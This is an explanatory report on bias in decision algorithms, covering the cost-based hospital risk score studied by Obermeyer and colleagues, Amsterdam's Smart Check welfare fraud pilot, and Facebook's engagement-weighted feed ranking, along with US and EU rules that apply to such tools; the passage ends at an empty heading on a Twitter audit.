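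The second figure shows that the gap in illness between the two groups was wide, but it is not a forecast of what a better score would achieve. The simulation exchanged patients in one direction only, so sick white patients below the cut-off stayed out. It also relied on how ill patients actually were, which no one can know in advance. The team later trained a model to predict illness, and Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of its highest-risk group. That result is a better guide to what a hospital could do about the gap.

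### Leaving out race

The makers deliberately left race out of the model's inputs, which were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. Leaving race out could not remove the disparity, because the disparity was in the costs that the model was learning to predict. To be accurate, the model has to predict a lower cost for Denise than for Carol, and Denise's claims from last year are enough for it to do so.

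Adding race as an input would probably have changed little, since the cost forecasts were already about right for both groups. The repair did not require race either. All the models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained left it out, yet one of them put nearly twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group as another. People who object to any use of race in allocating care could accept this repair, because it only moves sicker patients ahead of healthier ones. However, the hospital needed records of race to discover the problem.

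### The choice of label

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, with all figures in per cent.

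| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0 | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. A developer could have defended any of them as a measure of who would benefit. The models differed much more in which patients they selected than in how well they predicted.

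That makes the choice of label a decision about values, even if the people making it see it as a technical step. A hospital gives priority to the patients who will cost most if it uses the first model, to those heading for an emergency if it uses the second, and to those with the most illnesses if it uses the third. Better engineering cannot settle which of these groups deserves the nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a predictive algorithm.

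A label based on health has its own problems. Counting conditions gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure. The count also misses undiagnosed conditions, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may still get too low a score. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but testing that would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

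For the same reason, the study provides stronger evidence of the mechanism than of the harm. It shows that sicker Black patients lost places to healthier white ones, but it did not measure what happened to the health of those who missed out.

### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors also had a say in who enrolled, and those who knew their patients might have noticed someone like Denise. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

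Human review did little to correct the score in this case. The doctors saw patients' records, but nobody had told them that the same score meant something different for Black patients. Other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the result doesn't reflect only the doctors' judgement.

### Cost control or convenience?

One reading is that the makers built the tool to control costs. The patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a hospital typically gains or loses money depending on how much its patients' care costs. Care management programmes also aim at least partly to save money.

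On another reading, the makers used cost because the data were readily available. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that many datasets include cost data and that "you don't need to do any cleaning". Insurance claims record every bill in dollars, while records of illness are messier and harder to reduce to one number.

Habit probably contributed as well. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A model trained to predict illness would probably have scored worse. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar tools, so a desire for profit can't be the whole explanation.

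Obermeyer and colleagues agree that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. A programme meant to save money may save the most on patients with the highest future costs, and a hospital that overspends may have to cut other services. On this view, the score worked as intended, and the fault lies in the unequal spending that it accurately predicted.

But the argument works better for avoidable cost than for total cost. A nurse who helps a patient manage diabetes may prevent an emergency admission, but she won't make a necessary operation cheaper. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the evidence shows that these programmes don't lower overall spending. They work mainly by preventing acute crises, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home.

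In the table, the group chosen by total cost accounts for 18.7 per cent of the test patients' annual avoidable costs, and the group chosen by avoidable cost for 21.5 per cent. Even a manager who cared only about savings would have had a reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label, which also raised the Black share of the group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounts for 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs, only slightly less than the group chosen by total cost.

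Convenience and habit therefore seem a better explanation than a wish to save money, because makers who wanted savings could have chosen a label that served that goal better. But the study did not cover the makers' internal discussions, and they may have believed that total cost was good enough. A rejected design or a memo comparing the labels would be stronger evidence.

If the makers chose cost for convenience, showing them the disparity and helping them build a better label may be enough. A hospital that mainly wants to control costs may resist a label that brings in patients who have so far used little care. Once savings are the agreed aim, the choice between avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the label is a disagreement about whom the programme is for, and the Black share differs by 5.7 percentage points between the two.

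Payment terms sometimes make it easier to identify the value built into a system. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, where companies use AI to help decide whether a treatment qualifies for payment. The companies earn part of their fee from the savings on denials, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post that draws on records released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approval rate was 84 per cent after human clinical review. The fee is evidence that somebody valued savings, but it doesn't prove that this incentive caused the AI's lower approval rate, since a cautious system that sent every doubtful case to a person would also approve few requests on its own.

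### What the manufacturer did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the model. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the disparity. It also suggests that the company was not determined to predict cost alone.

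The 84 per cent describes scores in a dataset, not care that anyone received. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the company on a better predictor, which they hoped to include in a future version of the product. There seems to be no published evidence that hospitals adopted the new version or that the mix of patients in their programmes changed. Showing that the intervention worked would require comparing how ill enrolled patients were before and after the new label was introduced, and ideally following the health of patients whom the old score would have missed.

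The rest of the industry said little at first. Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

### New York's inquiry

The study did not name the product, but reporters and officials soon identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the group's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the officials also called discriminatory results, "whether intentional or not", unlawful in New York. It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

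The officials' point about intention matters here because the score's makers had left race out and chosen a label that much of their industry used. A law against deliberate discrimination would hardly apply to them, but one that covers discriminatory effects might.

### US rules on decision tools in 2026

In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule prohibits hospitals and other covered bodies from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper flowcharts, including tools that help determine who is eligible for care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A risk score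 for a care programme fits that description. Covered bodies must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care Rights*.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of this rule that concerned gender identity, but not the provision on decision tools. The rest of the rule remains in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026).

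A month later, in July 2026, HHS changed a related rule. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and the department's regulations had also covered practices with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. HHS removed that liability, arguing that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only along with other evidence of intent to discriminate.

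A gap in illness at equal scores, like the one in the study, would therefore no longer be enough under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* points out that the change applies only to Title VI, and that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under that law. Section 1557 still applies to decision tools, but it takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so lawyers may well dispute how far it covers tools that unintentionally disadvantage patients.

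The department's worry about decisions made by race applies less here, because the repaired label ranked patients by illness and cost without using race. A hospital could adopt it for purely medical reasons.

HHS is also withdrawing a rule on disclosure. Since January 2025, developers whose certified health record software includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a model card. These include its intended use, its training data, its known risks and how the developer validated it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to Nonalgorithmic, a rule issued in October 2026 ends both requirements from 28 December.

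The office responsible for the change argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other rules already dealt with the safety of algorithms. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office had earlier cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not for doctors at the bedside.

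A model card might have helped such staff notice that a tool's accuracy had been measured only against cost. But disclosure alone would probably not have exposed the problem with the 2019 score. The Society of Actuaries had published an evaluation based on cost prediction, and researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients with the same needs. No one with access to both the scores and the health records had compared the two.

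Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and they can check the scores themselves. With a year of scores and the following year's diagnoses and test results, a hospital can group patients by score and compare how ill the Black and white patients in each group are. The comparison is reliable only with enough patients, so a small clinic might have to pool its records with others.

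## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

The bias in the hospital risk score was found only after the score was in use, but Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to look for bias beforehand. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and made avoiding bias one of the project's written aims. Staff tested the model for bias, tried to remove what they found, asked welfare recipients for advice and let journalists examine the code. They then tried the model on real applicants, and the city stopped the project within months.

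### The scandals behind the project

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned.

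The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the risk model for using, among other things, whether a claimant was a Dutch national. It is less clear how much of the damage the model caused. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, but an earlier account by the same newsroom says the extent of the model's role remains unclear. The model helped select parents for investigation, but officials made the accusations.

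That earlier account is about Rotterdam, which had used a machine learning model since 2017 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. On average, the city selected the 1,000 highest-scoring people for investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They tested the other inputs too, and found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch.

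The model was also not very good at finding fraud. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 files out of 100, for example, the model would find one in 15. The city put it on hold in mid-2021, by its own account after internal assessments found bias that it could not eliminate. (The Pulitzer Center article credits the journalists' 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension, but the dates don't fit.)

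### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to an investigator if something looks wrong. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home, sometimes unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

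The city planned for Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding a real problem, and less bias. One document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. These documents are better evidence of the makers' values than most analysts get. They show that the city cared about fairness and also hoped to save money.

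The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised someone's score. A score above 0.56 meant "worth investigating".

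A high score did not lead directly to a refusal. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff would also receive training in using the model's output, as well as instructions meant to stop them from trusting it too much.

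The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations with known outcomes. However, the city admitted that staff had applied the label "worth investigating" subjectively, so the model might learn their prejudices along with their expertise. The past cases were also unlike the applications the model would sort. More than half of the training cases carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

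### Four measures of unfairness

The developers also had to define fairness precisely enough to test for it. They chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

wrongly flagged applicants in a group ÷ all applicants in that group

Statisticians would call this the false positive share. The city chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and it spreads that harm evenly.

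The city's measure leaves out how often a flag is wrong. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 10 applications in group A and 20 in group B contain a real problem. A model flags all of these, along with 10 sound applications in each group. By the city's measure the model is perfectly fair, since 10 in every 100 applicants in each group are wrongly flagged for investigation. But half of the 20 people flagged in group A have done nothing wrong, compared with a third of the 30 flagged in group B. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against someone in group A, and an investigator who treats all flags alike will be too suspicious of people flagged in that group.

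The developers could fix this by cutting the wrongful flags in group A from 10 to 5. Then a third of the flagged people in each group would have done nothing wrong. But 5 in 100 people in group A and 10 in 100 in group B would face a needless investigation, so the model would fail the city's test. To satisfy both measures, the developers would have to eliminate wrongful flags or let the model miss half of the real problems in group B.

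The same conflict appeared in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch (%) | Non-Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | How many of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.58 | 53.04 |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | How many of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.70 | 17.68 |
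| False positive rate | How many of those with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 25.86 | 43.88 |
| False discovery rate | How many of those it flagged had nothing to investigate? | 39.60 | 33.33 |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that staff judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications in the data, and 60 per cent of the others, to merit investigation. If staff were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, part of that difference came from their judgement.

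The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. That seems a little unfair, because someone whose flag is more likely to be wrong also has a complaint about equal treatment. But the city's choice is easy to defend if the investigation itself is the main harm. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit the total number of people wrongly investigated, so a city could meet the standard by wrongly investigating more Dutch people until the two shares matched.

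Lighthouse Reports never saw individual applicants' records, because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. The journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with unpublished internal reports.

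### The first test and the caseworkers' own bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

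The city then measured the bias of its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers' bias ran in the opposite direction, making them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

This makes it harder to explain the model's bias. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, one of the experts the city consulted, had warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn historical biases. But if the model had simply learned the caseworkers' habits, it should have shared their bias against women and Dutch nationals. It may have learned from how investigators judged the cases rather than from which cases caseworkers sent them. Or one of the 15 characteristics may have been more common among migrants for harmless reasons. For example, someone who has moved often has more past addresses. The published figures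 don't show which explanation is right.

### Reweighting the training data

To remove the bias against people with a non-Western nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled that way. The developers could count each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter cases, so that both sets add up to 50. If they did the reverse for the Western applicants, the two groups would look equally likely to be worth investigating, and the model would gain less by treating characteristics common among migrants as signs of risk.

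With Amsterdam's weights applied, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue, "because it was fair".

The adjusted model was fairer by one measure for the groups the city had chosen to correct for, but it was still biased against men. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The city had not checked for this because its analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

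The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it presents this as mathematically inevitable, like a game of whack-a-mole. When groups differ in how often they have real problems, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy every measure at once, but it can still improve on several. If the model in the earlier example had wrongly flagged 5 people in group A and 20 in group B, cutting the 20 to 10 would bring the groups closer together on all four measures. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants were already worse off on wrongful flags but better off on how reliable a flag was. Reducing their wrongful flags therefore tended to widen the gap in reliability.

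Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups exposed. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 of 100 Western applicants and 10 of 100 non-Western ones. It passes a test that compares these two groups even if, among the non-Western applicants, it wrongly flags 8 of 50 women and 2 of 50 men. The city could test for that combination too, but de Zwart pointed out that the next affected group might be migrant women in certain postcodes. As the groups get smaller, it also gets harder to tell bias from chance.

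### The Participation Council's objection

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city on work and income. Staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

It had three main objections, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city. It argued that some inputs, such as year of birth, were discriminatory. It also argued that the city was using personal data on a scale out of proportion to the problem, and was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

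The developers acted on the first objection. They removed age and other inputs that might lead to discrimination, and used fewer inputs overall. They also took more care to show that they were handling personal data responsibly. But they continued with the project, which the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. De Koning later said that the full Council would never have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group" and its members feared another scandal.

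That does not answer the argument about proportion. The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent, so for every 1,000 applicants the city would be scoring 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones. The city also claimed that the model was more proportionate, but it was comparing the model with its caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers investigate 70 of the 1,000 applicants and find 30 real problems, so 40 people are investigated for nothing. A model that found the same 30 problems with 50 investigations would reduce the number of people investigated for nothing to 20.

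Both calculations can be right. The city's argument depends on the model being more accurate than caseworkers, which a pilot could test. The Council also doubted that the model would add much, but it would object to scoring everyone even if the model worked well. A pilot could not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the state may do to the honest majority.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, said the members had wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The Council could influence the list of inputs, but not whether the city would build the model. Amsterdam's elected councillors had little say either. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, after staff had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

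### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time, people it flagged could face an investigation.

The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

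The extra flags have a plausible explanation. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of applications with a problem and 20 per cent of those without. If 50 of every 100 applications have a problem, roughly as in the training data, it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. If only 10 of every 100 do, it flags 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports thinks the developers could easily have dealt with this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. But the model would then have missed more real problems.

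The change in bias is less well explained. Chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women, for example, the model might have wrongly flagged 82 of 800 women and 67 of 800 men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women. A model that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would do so only about one time in 20. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test.

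The account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. According to it, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more detailed and rests on group totals supplied by the city, so it is probably the better guide to the model's performance. But the evidence on bias may indeed be inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

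There is little evidence about the effects on applicants. Some people presumably went through investigations that a better system would have spared them, but the published results do not cover how long their payments were delayed or how the experience affected them.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

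Applications then went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city listed its safeguards against bias in handling applications. A second employee checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. These safeguards may help, but the city had measured bias in who got investigated, and checking the final decision comes too late to prevent a needless investigation. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

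### Repair it, restrict it or give it up

De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, also thinks that fair systems will take trial and error, and asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The pilot gives some support to the case for more trial and error. The threshold was probably wrong, and the developers could have tested more groups and had caseworkers read the same applications as the model. They could also have investigated a random sample to learn how often each group makes errors and which errors both the model and the caseworkers miss. But this would mean investigating more people who had done nothing wrong, which the city was trying to avoid.

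Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government bodies, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, including that the system does not use protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check met that condition but, like the hospital score, still treated groups differently, so the system's results also need to be tested.

De Zwart, Amnesty International and some welfare recipients think governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. He also doubts that it is legitimate to judge what someone will do from data on past behaviour. But caseworkers also rely on past experience, and they discriminate too. Van der Vliet accepts this and says her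 group had always called the existing system discriminatory. For her, the more urgent problems are benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and the city's distrust of claimants, none of which a better model would solve.

The model's fairness on past applications was a poor guide to its fairness on new ones, and after four years' work it had no clear advantage over caseworkers. That was a good reason to stop the project, and anyone who proposes another now has the burden of proof. But the evidence doesn't show that a fair model is impossible, so the case against all such systems has to rest on the objection to scoring everyone. People will weigh that objection differently depending on how they value privacy, fraud prevention and public money.

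Bodaar has ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applications. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This algorithm's mistakes would probably hurt people less, but it would have to search the personal data of many people who had never asked for help.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest rules for permitted systems on those it classes as "high-risk", including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes an example very close to Smart Check: a tool that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate. The Commission considers the tool high-risk despite the human's role, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The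 Commission's guidelines on classification, published in draft in May 2026, are not binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. A city that built its own model would be both. Providers' duties include managing risks and taking steps to detect, prevent and correct bias. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also tell people when the system is used in decisions about them, and deployers that are public authorities must make sure the system is in an EU database.

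Before first using such a system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must identify who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must describe the human oversight and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the supervising authority.

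These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduced a model like Smart Check today could therefore run it unchanged for more than three years before these duties applied, although it would have to follow data protection and equality law throughout.

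Amsterdam had already done much of what the Act will require. It had assessed the effect on human rights, tested for bias, arranged for human checks, published a description of the system and monitored the pilot. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use, and Article 27 does not require a public body to consult the people affected, let alone follow their advice. The duty to monitor may be the most useful, since Amsterdam discovered the pilot's problems only by checking the results.

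The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to test for bias by ethnic origin. Since July, developers and users of all kinds of AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amsterdam had compared people by nationality, which puts a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco in the same group as one whose family has always lived in the Netherlands. Many victims of the childcare scandal were the children of migrants, so a test by nationality could miss some of the people the city was worried about. A city may now test with data on ethnic origin, but only if other data would not work, and it must delete the data afterwards. It may not share the data, so outside auditors would still have to send their tests to the city and trust it to run them.

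## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Amsterdam's developers had to turn fairness into a number before they could test for it. Social media companies similarly have to decide how to measure which posts are best before software can rank them. Most platforms rely mainly on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Critics blame this choice for angrier politics and harm to children. Researchers have tested the claim about politics in large experiments, and two American juries have considered the claim about children.

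### How the ranking works

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers the posts it could show. For each post, a model predicts the chance that this user will react in each of several ways. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

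In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to tweets, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a simpler platform predicts only likes and comments, and gives likes a weight of 1. The table shows how it would score three posts for one user, first with comments weighted at 5 and then at 30.

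| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score (comment = 5) | Score (comment = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A recipe | 15% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 2% | 4% | 0.22 | 1.22 |

With the lower weight, the photo ranks first and the insult last. The higher weight reverses the order, even though the user's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. The insult ranks first once a comment counts for more than about nine likes.

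Comments are a poor proxy for interest if the software counts "lovely beach!" and "you should be ashamed" the same way.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. That December the company drew up a plan to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and launched the change early in 2018, according to internal documents seen by Metz of CNN Business. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

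The company had two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said publicly that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internally, staff also feared that users who had stopped posting would eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, citing an "ethical duty" as well as the risk to the business. Both may have been sincere. Time on the platform did fall, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

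Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that misinformation and "toxicity" were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula rewarded. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a separate 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted an angry reaction five times as much as a like since 2017.

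People who wrote for the platform also changed what they wrote. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent, and attributed this to the change in the algorithm.

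These witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent, and a party that attacks its opponents may want to blame an algorithm for it. Their accounts make the mechanism plausible, but nobody compared the witnesses with similar publishers or parties that the change had not affected. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. His reply addresses the charge that Facebook caused the divisions, but not the narrower claim by Facebook's own researchers that the change had made the platform angrier.

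A decision in 2020 is better evidence of the company's priorities. The formula boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on far down a chain of reshares. Early tests found that reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

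So Zuckerberg was unwilling to accept a large drop in the measure to reduce false and divisive content. The measure had begun, at least officially, as a stand-in for well-being, but by then it had become a goal in its own right. In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

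Conservatives had a different complaint about the 2018 change. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, said "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. In the first half of 2018 the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46 per cent of its traffic, far more than BuzzFeed or ABC News. But Topix, known for its local community forums, lost 53 per cent, and a formula that favoured friends over publishers would hurt any site that depended heavily on Facebook. To prove his claim, Parscale would need the kind of evidence Facebook's other critics have, such as a memo showing that somebody considered the political effect and chose it.

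### An audit of Twitter

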